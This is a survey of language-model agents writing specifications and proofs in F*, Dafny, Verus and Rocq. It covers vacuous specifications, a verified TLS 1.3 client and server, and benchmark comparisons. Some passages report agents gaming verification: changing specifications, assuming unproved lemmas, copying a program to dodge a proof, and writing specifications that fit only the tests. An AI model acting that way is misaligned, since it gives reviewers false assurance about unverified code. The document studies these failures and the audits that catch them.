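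Swamy and Lahiri warn that the other 44 specifications may still have gaps, since each test covers only a small example. Dijkstra's algorithm was among the 44, so its test did not expose the weakness in the definition of predecessors, unless somebody had already changed that definition. An agent could also write a specification that fits only the tests. Swamy and Lahiri have not seen this happen, but they suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents that write the specifications.

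### Evidence from Verus and Dafny

Other groups have found the same problem in Verus and Dafny. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 small Rust programs. One of the programs returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. Verus verified it against a generated specification that required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], that specification would accept [9].

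Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. They tested the specifications on sample inputs and outputs, looked for trivial ones, and tried to prove each equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because Verus may fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent even when they are. Over half of them failed only the equivalence check. About 1,700 results, or 24% of those accepted, had stronger evidence of a defect, usually an example that the specification handled incorrectly.

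Empty specifications were rare, and only 104 results were flagged as trivial. More often, a specification looked reasonable but differed from the reference. The group also reviewed 61 references that its screening had picked out, and 36 of them appeared to have defects. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4, so newer ones might well do better.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more extreme result for Claude Opus 4.7. The study reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny programs that are then translated into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had therefore checked that they terminated and used their data properly, but not that they gave the right answers. The result provides little evidence about the model's ability, because the example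 in the prompt also lacked a postcondition and the model followed it. But an acceptance rate is meaningless without knowing what Dafny had to check.

The group's own system requires every program to refer to a separately defined specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the translation or the tests could also explain some failures.

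Current models can often write good specifications when asked only for that. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The group extended Verus to run the specifications on test cases, including inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and those of the other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. The group illustrates a typical mistake with a specification that lets a search return any position of a number when the problem asks for the first.

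Agarwal and colleagues also tried using a language model as the judge, and it missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught. Swamy's reviewing agents similarly overlooked the needless loop.

### Formalizing intent

Even a true and useful theorem can leave out what the user wanted. The F* manual returns to its request for a function that reverses a list, with a proof that reversing twice gives back the original. The following function meets that requirement:

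```
let rev l = l
```

The "reverse" function returns the list unchanged, so applying it twice gives back the original. The specification matches the property the user requested, but the user assumed that "reverse" needed no further definition.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean turning an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. This is hard because only the user can say whether a specification is right, so he looks for ways to find likely mistakes automatically and ask the user a few easy questions about the rest.

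One method tests the specification before anybody writes the program. The specification should accept an input with its correct output, and reject the same input when a tool has changed the output to a wrong one. (Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but Lahiri and the Verus groups use the words in opposite senses.) Lahiri applied this test to a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but for the arrays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 it accepted the result 2 as well as the correct result 2, 3, and it accepted an empty result for any input. Requiring an element to occur in the result exactly when it occurs in both arrays fixes the specification.

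The verifier itself can run such tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a system that gives Dafny deliberately wrong expected results, one at a time. If Dafny verifies any of them, the specification is faulty and the model has to try again. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak on one attempt, too strong on another and correct on a third. Dafny verified the program each time, and only the tests exposed the two faulty postconditions.

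These methods need correct examples to start from, and a request may be too vague to supply them. "Remove the duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if every repeated number should disappear, 1, 3, 4. TiCoder, a system developed by Lahiri and his colleagues, has a model write several programs for the same request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for the specification of a hashtable, where the user would have to think of the case in which the table is full.

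For some kinds of software, a specialised language can make the specification much shorter. 3DGen, another system from Lahiri's group, has agents translate the written standard for a network format into 3D, EverParse's language for describing binary formats. EverParse then generates a verified parser, so nobody has to review the code or the proof. The group produced parsers for 20 standard formats this way. A person still has to compare the 3D description with the standard, and 3DGen generates test inputs to help find any differences.

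## A verified TLS 1.3 implementation and the methods built for agents

Unlike a textbook algorithm, which returns a result and stops, a web server may run for months, and its correct reply to a message often depends on earlier messages. In 2026 the F* developers had agents write such a service, a client and server for TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures web connections. F*'s *Stateful Services* reports that it has nearly 150,000 lines of F* and Pulse. That probably makes it the largest agent-written F* development so far.

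*A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* reports that GPT-5.5, running in Copilot CLI, produced a first verified version in about two weeks. The tokens cost around \$3,000, or roughly 2 cents per line if that version was about as long as the current one, compared with less than 1 cent per line for the list-reversal example. The developers don't say how long people spent directing the agents.

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. The project supports one common configuration, with X25519 for agreeing on keys, ChaCha20-Poly1305 for encryption and SHA-256 as the hash function. The programs cannot resume an earlier session, so every connection goes through a full handshake. They also cannot send data before the handshake ends or replace the keys during a connection.

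### Refinement on a two-state session

The TLS proof uses a method called state-machine refinement. A state machine describes a service by its possible states and the steps between them. Suppose that a session is either closed or open, that `Hello` opens it and that `Bye` closes it:

```
let step (s:state) (m:message) : state & reply =
  match s, m with
  | Closed, Hello -> (Open, Ok)
  | Open, Bye -> (Closed, Ok)
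  | _ -> (s, Error)
```

A real program receives bytes rather than values such as `Hello`, and it has to store the state in memory. Suppose byte 1 stands for `Hello` and byte 2 for `Bye`, and the program replies with 0 for `Ok` and 255 for `Error`. It stores 0 while the session is closed and 1 while it is open. The program refines the state machine if the state machine allows everything the program does.

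The proof starts with the message format. A parser must recover every message from the bytes that represent it. If the format encoded both `Hello` and `Bye` as byte 1, no parser could tell them apart, and the proof would fail.

The proof also needs an invariant that connects the program's memory to the state machine. Here it states that the stored number matches the state, and that some sequence of allowed steps from the closed state accounts for all the bytes received and sent so far. The programmer proves that the invariant is true at the start and that the program preserves it each time it handles a message:

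| Byte received | Message | State afterwards | Stored number | Byte sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | Closed | 0 | none |
| 1 | `Hello` | Open | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | `Hello` | Open | 1 | 255 |
| 2 | `Bye` | Closed | 0 | 0 |

When the first `Hello` arrives, the session is closed and the stored number is 0. The state machine moves to `Open` and replies `Ok`, so the program must store 1 and send 0. If the programmer forgets to store 1, the invariant is false because the state is `Open` but the number is still 0, and F* rejects the program. Once F* accepts the program, a reviewer can learn how the session behaves by reading `step`, without reading the code that handles bytes and memory.

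The proof could still replace the true history with an empty one after `Hello` and `Bye` without violating the invariant, because the session is closed and the stored number is 0, as at the start. To prevent this, the F* developers require snapshots, which are ghost records of past histories. The programmer must prove that the current history continues every earlier snapshot. An empty history does not continue one that contains `Hello` and `Bye`.

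### From a calculator to TLS

The F* developers, working with an agent, turned this method into a typeclass, which lists the definitions and proofs that every implementation must supply. They first tried it on a calculator service, which keeps a stack of up to ten integers and handles requests such as "push 5" and "add".

Without the typeclass, an agent had already written a calculator that passed its network tests, but it had also invented its own specification, and a reviewer would have had to study all of it. With the typeclass, GPT-5.5 produced a verified version without human help. The code and proofs are about 4,500 lines long and compile to about 300 lines of C. A reviewer needs to read only the calculator's state machine and check that the implementation names that state machine as its specification.

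The typeclass also lets a message handler report failure, for example because the output buffer is too small. The developers print the exact condition for success but not the conditions for failure. These also need review, because a handler allowed to refuse any message could do nothing useful and still pass verification, like the hashtable insertion in AutoCLRS, whose specification allowed it to fail every time. The network tests give some protection against this.

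The agents then wrote the TLS client using the calculator as an example, and the server using the client as an example. The TLS state is much larger than the calculator's stack. It includes the configuration, the stage of the handshake, the keys, and logs of all messages and events. Some steps respond to messages from the network, while others are local, such as deriving a key or checking a certificate.

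The state machine allows each step only under certain conditions. A client may send its opening message, `ClientHello`, only when the handshake has just started, and this step adds the message to the transcript from which both sides later derive keys. A client may record that the server's signature is valid only if the signature-checking function accepts it. F* would reject client code that skipped this check, because the code would take a step that the state machine forbids.

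A reviewer who trusts the typeclass can skip more than 130,000 lines of implementation and proof, but the state machine itself takes a few thousand lines. That is comparable to the roughly 5,000 lines of specification for all 52 algorithms in AutoCLRS. Because the state machine describes a single protocol, a reviewer can't divide it into small independent pieces.

### What is proved about TLS, and what is assumed

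The agents wrote the state machine from their background knowledge of TLS, using RFC 8446, the official standard, as a reference. If they misread the standard, the implementation may repeat the mistake, and the refinement proof will still succeed. The developers therefore looked for other evidence that the state machine is correct.

One piece of evidence is a lemma that the client and server have derived the same keys if both have completed the handshake and their logs agree on all seven handshake messages, from `ClientHello` to the client's final message. The agents could not have proved this if the specification had left out how either side derives a key.

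The lemma relies on an assumption about X25519. Each side has a private number and publishes a value computed from it, and each combines its own private number with the other's public value. The assumption is that both get the same result. An older method with the same structure shows why this is plausible. Suppose both sides start from 2 and keep only remainders after division by 11. The client picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The server picks 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16, which leaves 5. Then

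client: 5³ = 125, which leaves 4
server: 8⁴ = 4096, which leaves 4

Both have computed 2¹² in different ways. X25519 does the corresponding calculation with points on a curve.

The developers also assume that decrypting a message encrypted with ChaCha20-Poly1305 gives back the original. They say both assumptions could be proved, but they used the existing verified code from HACL* instead of redoing this work.

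The lemma would not detect a mistake that the client and server share. If both used the wrong label when deriving a key, for instance, their keys would still match. A test against independently written software can detect this, because the other program would derive a different key and be unable to decrypt the messages. The developers ran such tests with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, and their client connected to an OpenSSL server and an OpenSSL client connected to their server.

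These tests would not catch a client that accepted forged certificates, because it would also connect to an honest server. The condition on signature checks addresses part of this risk, but unverified OpenSSL code decides whether the certificate itself is valid. The tested programs also include a few hundred lines of unverified C for starting up and using the network. The verified part compiles to about 45,000 lines of C, a third of which EverParse generated for reading and writing messages.

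The developers do not prove any cryptographic security properties, such as that an attacker who controls the network learns nothing about the data. They don't consider the programs ready for production, and they recommend further checks of speed and side channels, such as running times that reveal something about a key.

A similar project outside F* gives reason to take these limits seriously. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK, another language for verified programs. The code includes TLS 1.3, other security protocols and a messaging client. A person supervised the agent but wrote no code. The prover established 49,280 separate claims, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

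### The human-written work behind it

The agents built on Project Everest, a large earlier effort to verify web security software in F*. It had produced many verified components for TLS, including miTLS, HACL*, EverCrypt and EverParse. The new implementation uses HACL* and EverParse directly, so people had already done most of the hard work on the cryptographic algorithms and the parser generator.

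The agents may also have learned from miTLS, the earlier TLS implementation in F*. The developers do not report whether the agents consulted it, but its code has been public for years, and GPT-5.5 may well have been trained on it. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on their test projects.

F*'s developers say that the earlier Everest project never completed the main proof about the handshake's state machine. The agents completed such a proof for one configuration, but without the security properties. Their work is a substantial advance on Everest, though it does not finish everything that project set out to do.

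### Rubrics, templates and audits

The F* manual divides the guidance that people give agents into three kinds. A rubric sets the criteria for an acceptable answer, a template shows what a good answer looks like, and an audit checks for problems that the rubric misses. The table compares the TLS project with a small task, proving that applying an existing list-reversal function twice returns the original list.

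| | List reversal | TLS | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The fixed statement of the lemma | The typeclass for refinement | F*, once a person has approved the rubric |
| Template | Hints about the proof and how to run F* | The calculator, then the client | Nothing, since a template only guides the agent |
| Audit | Whether the agent changed the function, and whether it reverses 1, 2, 3 | The key lemma and the OpenSSL tests | F* and test programs, with a person deciding what to check |

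F* can check the list-reversal proof automatically because the lemma's statement is fixed. The audit is still necessary because an agent could replace the function with one that returns its input unchanged. A program can find this change by comparing the files, and requiring a proof that the function turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1 would also expose it. A person, or a model acting as a reviewer, has to judge requirements that nobody has stated formally, such as whether the code uses the intended algorithm.

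A good rubric can cover a very large change. In one case described by F*'s developers, human experts wrote precise dependent types for a set of functions. Agents then used existing proofs in the repository as templates to produce a pull request (a proposed change to a project) with 253 commits across hundreds of files. The types guaranteed that the new code was correct, so the audit could focus on other properties, such as the speed of the generated C.

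Templates have a drawback that the table doesn't show. An agent that copies a template's structure also copies its flaws, and the TLS server is two steps removed from the calculator. The typeclass limits the risk of copying errors in correctness, because F* checks the calculator, client and server separately against the same requirements, but it doesn't protect against slow or needlessly complicated code.

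### The experience report

Ioannidis and colleagues report three kinds of work, which differ in how much of the specification exists beforehand. For a new data structure in a standard library, someone has to decide what each operation should guarantee. When agents port a proof to a new framework, a specification already exists, so the main risk is that porting changes its meaning.

Translations of unverified code into a formal language are the hardest to judge because the agents have to infer the specification from code that may be wrong. Suppose a function should accept passwords of at least 8 characters, but the code accepts only those with more than 8. An agent that describes the code accurately will specify "more than 8" and correctly prove that the function meets this specification, leaving the mistake in place.

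F*'s *A proof-oriented language & verification framework* also warns that a proof about a model of a program does not automatically verify the original program. The F* developers also offer PAL, which avoids a separate model. A programmer writes specifications and loop invariants directly in a C file. PAL translates the file to Pulse, and an ordinary C compiler ignores the additions.

Ioannidis and colleagues say that the expert's contribution "reduces to" describing the problem in ordinary language, reviewing the specifications that agents write and occasionally supplying a key invariant, as Swamy did for the reader-writer lock. But this description omits some of the work behind the largest results. People also helped design the typeclass for TLS, chose the calculator as a first step and wrote the types for the 253-commit change. Few programmers without experience in verification could do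 these things.

The same projects suggest that agents do well when F* gives clear feedback on each attempt and there is a working example to imitate, and badly when progress depends on an invariant that nobody has found yet. These are anecdotal observations by experts who chose their own tasks. The report's abstract in the conference programme nevertheless claims that this way of working has "crossed the threshold of practical usefulness". The published abstract replaces that phrase with the experts' estimate of the time they saved.

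### Faster feedback and written advice

An agent may run F* hundreds of times during a proof, so delays add up. If it changes only the last of 40 definitions in a file and reruns F* on the whole file from the command line, F* checks the first 39 again. FStar-MCP, which Ioannidis built on an existing F* editor extension, keeps F* running and records which parts of a file have already passed. An agent can also have several F* sessions open at once.

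Swamy used FStar-MCP for AutoCLRS and found that it made checking faster, but that agents often ran F* from the command line instead. He did not publish timings. A controlled comparison would have to time agents on the same proofs with and without the tool.

The F* developers also publish proof-copilot, a plugin for Copilot CLI and Claude Code. It contains an agent called `fstar-coder`, which writes specifications and programs and repairs failed proofs, and advice for agents on F*, Pulse, Karamel and Z3. GPT-5.5 used the plugin when it built the calculator. Nobody has reported a run on the same task without the plugin, so its effect is unknown.

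FStarLang advises agents to divide long proofs into lemmas, reduce a failing proof to the smallest version that still fails, and look in the F* manual for common patterns. It also advises them to keep the limit on Z3's effort low, which makes proofs less likely to break after a small change elsewhere.

### Accounts from outside the F* team

Nearly all the evidence about agents in F* comes from people who develop the language. One exception is *Experiment with F\*, formally verified components generated via Claude* (Stringy, 2026), a draft pull request from April 2026 for the collector of StackRox, a security product for software containers. Stringy used Claude Opus 4.6 to replace a data structure that stores ranges of network addresses.

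The replacement follows a common pattern in F*. A purely functional radix tree serves as the specification, and a Pulse version works with actual memory. According to the commit messages, proofs without `admit` show that searching and inserting in Pulse give the same results as in the functional version. Karamel translates the Pulse code to C, and a small C++ wrapper connects it to the rest of the program. An earlier commit labels part of the functional specification as admitted, so the proofs may not cover everything.

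The wrapper is not verified, and two of the mistakes in this experiment occurred there. It initially reported success even when the inserted range was already present. It also used the wrong search to check whether a stored range contains another range. Suppose the tree contains only the range from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.255.255, and the program checks whether a stored range contains the larger range from 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255. The wrapper searched only for a range containing the address 10.0.0.0. The verified search correctly found the stored range, but that range is too small to contain the larger one. Later commits fixed both mistakes.

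The experiment shows that someone outside the F* team could add agent-written F* code to an existing program within 18 commits. It is weaker evidence that the approach is useful in practice, because the pull request is still a draft and its description is a blank template that doesn't explain why the change was made or what effort it took.

Spiwack (2026) is more sceptical in *Are we formal proofs yet?*. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, used Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, to build a small SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. He wrote the specifications and left almost all of the code and proofs to an agent.

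He was impressed that the agent could change several files at once. When a proof failed because a lemma was missing elsewhere, the agent added it, and when he changed a definition, it repaired the proofs that depended on it. He estimates that working this way was considerably faster than writing the program and proofs by hand. It was probably slower than writing the program without proofs, partly because his main invariant was about 50 lines long and he got it wrong at first.

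He also had to watch the agent closely. It changed specifications, assumed lemmas it should have proved, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. He guessed that the proofs used roughly a hundred times as many tokens as the code, and he often used up his weekly allowance in under two days. He recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place with very short proofs, so a reviewer can see when an agent changes them.

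Spiwack is more optimistic about maintaining existing proofs. He cites a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory, which Swamy ported from one version of F* to another. The port still seemed to Spiwack to take a lot of work, but much less than it would have taken by hand.

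## Why results for F* and Dafny differ

Published scores for Dafny are much higher than those for F*. In 2024, fine-tuned StarCoder solved 44% of the problems in the intra-project F* test. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) reported 68% for Claude 3 Opus on 782 Dafny programs, and by 2026 the best scores on those programs were above 90%. These scores are weak evidence that Dafny is much easier for language models, because a model has far less to write in DafnyBench than in the F* benchmark, and the newest Dafny scores come from newer models that could correct their mistakes.

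### What DafnyBench leaves for the model

Dafny looks more like an ordinary programming language than F* does. Its programs can have variables and loops, as in Python or C++. The programmer uses `requires` to state what a piece of code may assume and `ensures` to state what it must guarantee. *Automating Induction with an SMT Solver* (Leino, 2011) describes how Dafny translates a program into Boogie, an intermediate language for verifiers, and then into formulas for Z3.

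The copy of DafnyBench on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes a small program that adds two numbers in steps of 1. It works like this one:

```
method Add(a:int, b:int) returns (sum:int)
  requires b >= 0
  ensures sum == a + b
{
  sum := a;
  var count := 0;
  while count < b
    invariant count <= b
    invariant sum == a + count
  {
    sum := sum + 1;
    count := count + 1;
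  }
}
```

As in the Pulse loop that multiplies by repeated addition, the invariants show that `count` has reached `b` when the loop ends, so `sum` equals `a + b`. Without them, Z3 has no information about the earlier passes, and the proof fails.

Loughridge and colleagues deleted every assertion and loop invariant from their programs and had models put back enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. They did not mark where the deleted lines had been. An answer counted only if it preserved the `requires` and `ensures` clauses and did not switch verification off. The deleted lines make up about 14% of an average program, so the model received most of the text it had to return.

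For the same task, the F* benchmark would give a model only a type, such as `a:int -> b:nat -> sum:int{sum = a + b}`, and the model would have to write the program as well as any proof. This is easier here, because the model can answer `fun a b -> a + b` and avoid the loop. A parser or a lemma about packet headers has no such shortcut, and the model has to find the right definitions in a large project.

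The rules of the two benchmarks differ too:

| | DafnyBench | First F* benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives | Specification and program in one file | Goal type and selected parts of a project |
| Model writes | Assertions and loop invariants | The whole definition |
| Calls to lemmas | Already in the program | Part of the answer |
| Proofs the solver finds alone | Still in the test | Not in the test |
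| Attempts | Up to ten, with error messages | Ten, without error messages |

The solver's own proofs matter a great deal. Dafny verifies 26.9% of the DafnyBench programs with all the assertions and invariants missing, so a model can score 26.9% by returning every program unchanged. Chakraborty and colleagues removed lemmas that Z3 proves alone from the F* benchmark. If we leave the corresponding programs out of DafnyBench, the score of Claude 3 Opus falls from 67.8% to

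(67.8 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9) ≈ 56%

The same calculation lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 44.0% to about 23%. The model solved 29.8% of the intra-project F* problems, so this change alone removes Dafny's apparent advantage for that model. The calculation assumes that the models solved all the programs that needed no help. If they failed on a few of those, they did slightly better on the rest. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which problems the researchers kept. This doesn't show that F* is easier, because the F* test also contains simply typed definitions that accept almost any answer.

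### Newer models and error messages

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues ran newer models on the same 782 programs. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2%, and 96.8% were solved by at least one of the models. According to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the researchers kept the original prompts and scoring rules, so the increase since 2024 is good evidence of progress in the models. Comparing a 2026 score for Dafny with a 2024 score for F* mixes this progress with any difference between the languages.

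*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could make up to 20 attempts at each program. A language model proposes a complete file. The agent rejects the file if it weakens the specification or contains an escape hatch. Otherwise, it runs Dafny, then has a second model look for other ways of cheating. On the next attempt, the first model receives its previous file, the errors and notes on what it has learned so far. The table gives the percentage of DafnyBench programs that each model solved.

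| Model | One attempt | With AxDafny |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 54.1 | 85.3 |

Breen and colleagues describe the 92.7% as 6.5 points above the best earlier result. But Bursuc and colleagues had already reported 89.2% for Opus 4.1, so the lead is 3.5 points.

GPT-5.5 and the best models of 2024 all solved about 54% of the programs at the first attempt. The older models levelled off at around 65% after five attempts, while GPT-5.5 gained more than 30 points. Most of its advantage therefore came from what it did after Dafny rejected an answer. The models in the first F* benchmark were never given error messages, so their scores don't include this kind of gain. The gain would have been smaller in 2024, and even the roughly 11 points in DafnyBench may partly reflect extra attempts rather than the error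 messages.

### Writing the program as well

Breen and colleagues built a second benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, which is closer to the F* task. It has 250 programming competition problems with Dafny specifications, and the model has to write both the program and the proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in one attempt, compared with about 54% of DafnyBench. AxDafny raised the score to 56.4%, solving 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

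Both tests use the same language, so a change of task alone can change a score by more than 40 points. Part of this drop must come from the difficulty of competition problems. The experiment by Bursuc and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it includes 443 tasks made by deleting both the code and the proof from DafnyBench programs. Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of these, 22 points less than when it only had to restore the annotations. The comparison is still inexact, because Bursuc and colleagues filtered the 443 tasks for quality and gave each model five attempts, whereas the original DafnyBench rules allowed ten.

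A model that writes its own program can also choose one that is easy to verify. Breen and colleagues translated the verified competition solutions into Python and ran them on the competition's tests. Only 32 of the 75 solutions to easy problems passed, as did 6 of the 52 solutions to medium problems. The rest ran out of time or memory, partly because the specifications limit neither and partly because the Python that Dafny generates is slow. The F* benchmark gives models the same freedom, since its goal types usually specify what a function returns but not how fast it runs. This freedom makes writing a whole program somewhat easier than it looks, but the scores for it are still much lower.

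### The same lemma in Dafny

Dafny also does some work that F* leaves to the programmer. Here is a Dafny version of `append_count`, the lemma about counting a value in two joined lists, for lists of integers:

```
datatype List = Nil | Cons(head:int, tail:List)

function Append(xs:List, ys:List): List {
  match xs
  case Nil => ys
  case Cons(first, rest) => Cons(first, Append(rest, ys))
}

function Count(v:int, xs:List): nat {
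  match xs
  case Nil => 0
  case Cons(first, rest) =>
    (if first == v then 1 else 0) + Count(v, rest)
}

lemma AppendCount(v:int, xs:List, ys:List)
  ensures Count(v, Append(xs, ys))
       == Count(v, xs) + Count(v, ys)
{ }
```

The functions and the statement are the same as in F*. The proof is the empty pair of braces at the end. In F*, the author had to split the list into two cases and call the lemma on `rest`, because Z3 does not do induction.

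Z3 doesn't do induction for Dafny either. Instead, Dafny sets it up before calling Z3. Leino (2019), in *Automatic Induction*, explains that Dafny inserts a statement at the start of every lemma that calls the lemma for all smaller arguments at once. (This is harmless, since a lemma never runs.) For `AppendCount`, Z3 therefore receives the fact that

Count(v′, Append(xs′, ys′)) = Count(v′, xs′) + Count(v′, ys′)

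whenever (v′, xs′, ys′) comes before (v, xs, ys) in a fixed order. The order compares the first arguments, then the second if the first are equal, and then the third. The proof needs this fact for v, `rest` and ys. The first arguments are equal and `rest` is part of `xs`, so this case is among those that Dafny supplies. Z3 can then finish the proof by replacing the functions with their definitions, as it does in F*.

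Leino doesn't print this lemma or report a run of it, so the claim that an empty body is enough is an inference from his description. But he gives similar examples in his earlier paper, where Dafny proved 45 of 47 problems from a collection designed to test automatic induction. One states that if you drop n elements from a list, the length of the result is the original length minus n, or 0 if the list is too short. Dafny proved it with an empty body in 0.025 seconds.

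The method fails when the default order is wrong. Suppose `Range(start, len)` builds a list of `len` consecutive integers beginning with `start`, and the lemma states that the list has length `len`. The proof needs the lemma for `start + 1` and `len - 1`. But the default order compares `start` first, and `start + 1` is larger than `start`, so Dafny does not supply this case and rejects the empty proof. If the programmer adds `decreases len`, Dafny compares only `len` and the proof succeeds.

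Other proofs need an idea that Dafny cannot supply this way. To prove that sorting a list preserves its length, Leino had to call another lemma and add a case distinction. The official Dafny tutorial *Lemmas and Induction* has a lemma about skipping through an array, and Dafny also rejects that lemma when its body is empty.

The effect of automatic induction on the benchmark scores is hard to estimate. It should help most with short lemmas about lists and other recursive data, while much of the F* corpus concerns bytes and memory. The effect also depends on which problems are tested. The F* benchmark filters out lemmas that Z3 can prove alone. Z3 cannot prove `append_count` alone in F*, so the lemma remains as one of the easier proofs. The same filter would remove it from a Dafny benchmark, leaving proofs that are harder on average and raising F* scores relative to Dafny's. Without the filter,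 a model gets credit for these lemmas in Dafny whatever it writes.

Reported ratios of proof to code are lower for Dafny than for F* and related languages, but this is only weak evidence that Dafny programs need less proof text in general. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) found 1.14 lines of specification and proof per line of ordinary code and tests in ten studies of verified algorithms and data structures. Developers of large systems in F* and related languages report 3 to 5 lines of proof per line of code. However, the Dafny figure counts tests as code, and a cryptographic library is harder to verify than a typical data structure.

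### Types, names and syntax

F* has a more expressive type system. For example, an F* function can return an integer when its argument is `true` and a list when it is `false`, with the type

```
b:bool -> (if b then int else list int)
```

Dafny has no types of this kind. Chakraborty and colleagues note that many F* programs resemble programs in Dafny or Verus, but that F* also allows some higher-order definitions that other SMT-assisted languages cannot express. (A higher-order function takes or returns other functions.) Such definitions could be harder for a model because it has to work out the types before writing the code.

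They cannot explain most of the low F* scores, though. Fine-tuned StarCoder failed on almost two fifths of the simply typed problems in the intra-project test, and programmers could write those types in many ordinary languages. The model also did better on dependently typed definitions than on proofs. A lemma such as `append_count` needs no unusual types, as the Dafny version shows.

Names are a more likely source of difficulty. Most of the fine-tuned models' errors in F* came from names that F* could not find. A DafnyBench answer consists of assertions and invariants, which are formulas about variables in the file, so the model can usually write them without knowing the name of any library lemma. Any lemma calls in the original program are still there, because Loughridge and colleagues deleted only assertions and invariants.

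This difference comes mostly from the task, because Dafny programs also call lemmas by name. For instance, the loop in the official Dafny tutorial calls `SkippingLemma(a, index)` before it jumps ahead in the array. If a benchmark deleted such calls and models had to find the lemma in a large project, they would probably make up names in Dafny too. Models would also make up fewer names in F* if a benchmark deleted only assertions.

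Syntax seems to matter less. Loughridge and colleagues point out that Dafny's designers made it similar to popular languages so that programmers could learn it easily, whereas F* resembles OCaml, which is less common in training data. But GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models had largely learned F*'s syntax and still failed on most problems. Today's agents can also read the manual and fix syntax errors within seconds.

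### How much Dafny and F* the models had seen

The counts for 2024 don't show that there was much more Dafny code than F* code. Without such a difference, the gap between their results can't be explained by the usual reason given for poor results in verification languages, which is that models have seen too little code in them.

Zhang and colleagues found about 29,600 F* files in The Stack v2. Loughridge and colleagues searched GitHub for all public Dafny files up to the end of 2023 and found about 15,000, or around 5,000 after removing near-copies. Only about a fifth of those passed verification with their version of Dafny, though some of the others may have been written for a different version. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different collections, which may treat copies differently, but it gives no reason to think that the models of 2024 had seen more Dafny than F*.

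The balance may have changed since. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 120,000 Dafny files, eight times as many as in the 2023 collection. The same search found about 400 million Python files. The Dafny count probably includes many copies and programs that language models wrote. *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) added more than 100,000 machine-written verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verifier for C. Its agents take ideas from descriptions of open-source projects, write small programs, repair the ones that fail and extend the ones that pass.

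Training on this data substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter model's ability to verify programs that people had written. PoPilot had improved similarly after training on existing F* definitions. More data evidently helps in both languages, but a shortage of data doesn't necessarily explain the difference between them. In 2024, more F* code than Dafny code was available in a form suitable for training. Poesia and colleagues call DafnyBench, which has fewer than 800 files, the largest public dataset of Dafny programs before their own, while the first F* corpus had 2,060 files.

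The kind of code may matter more than the amount. DafnyBench includes 62 textbook programs and 164 that researchers translated from short Python exercises. A model's training data contains many versions of such programs in other languages, but a particular EverParse function may appear only in EverParse. To separate the effect of familiar problems from that of a familiar language, researchers would have to test models on the same problems in F* and Dafny.

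### The same problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Two recent benchmarks attempt this, but neither includes F*. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, about half new or translated from another benchmark. They call writing a program and its proof from a formal specification "vericoding". Models had five attempts on most tasks and received the error messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks that at least one of nine models solved.

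| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested tasks | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| 172 tasks from a verified-code collection | 95.9 | 77.9 | 44.2 |
| 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |

Dafny leads throughout, but the order of Verus and Lean depends on the tasks. The figures for single models are lower. Opus 4.1 was best in Dafny with 67.5%, and GPT-5 was best in Verus with 30.9% and in Lean with 17.9%.

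Language models translated many of the specifications, so the versions in different languages are not always equivalent. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five accepted answers for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones. Many of the weak specifications were in Verus. Since a weak specification makes a task easier, these errors probably don't explain why Verus scored lower than Dafny, but they make the size of the gap unreliable.

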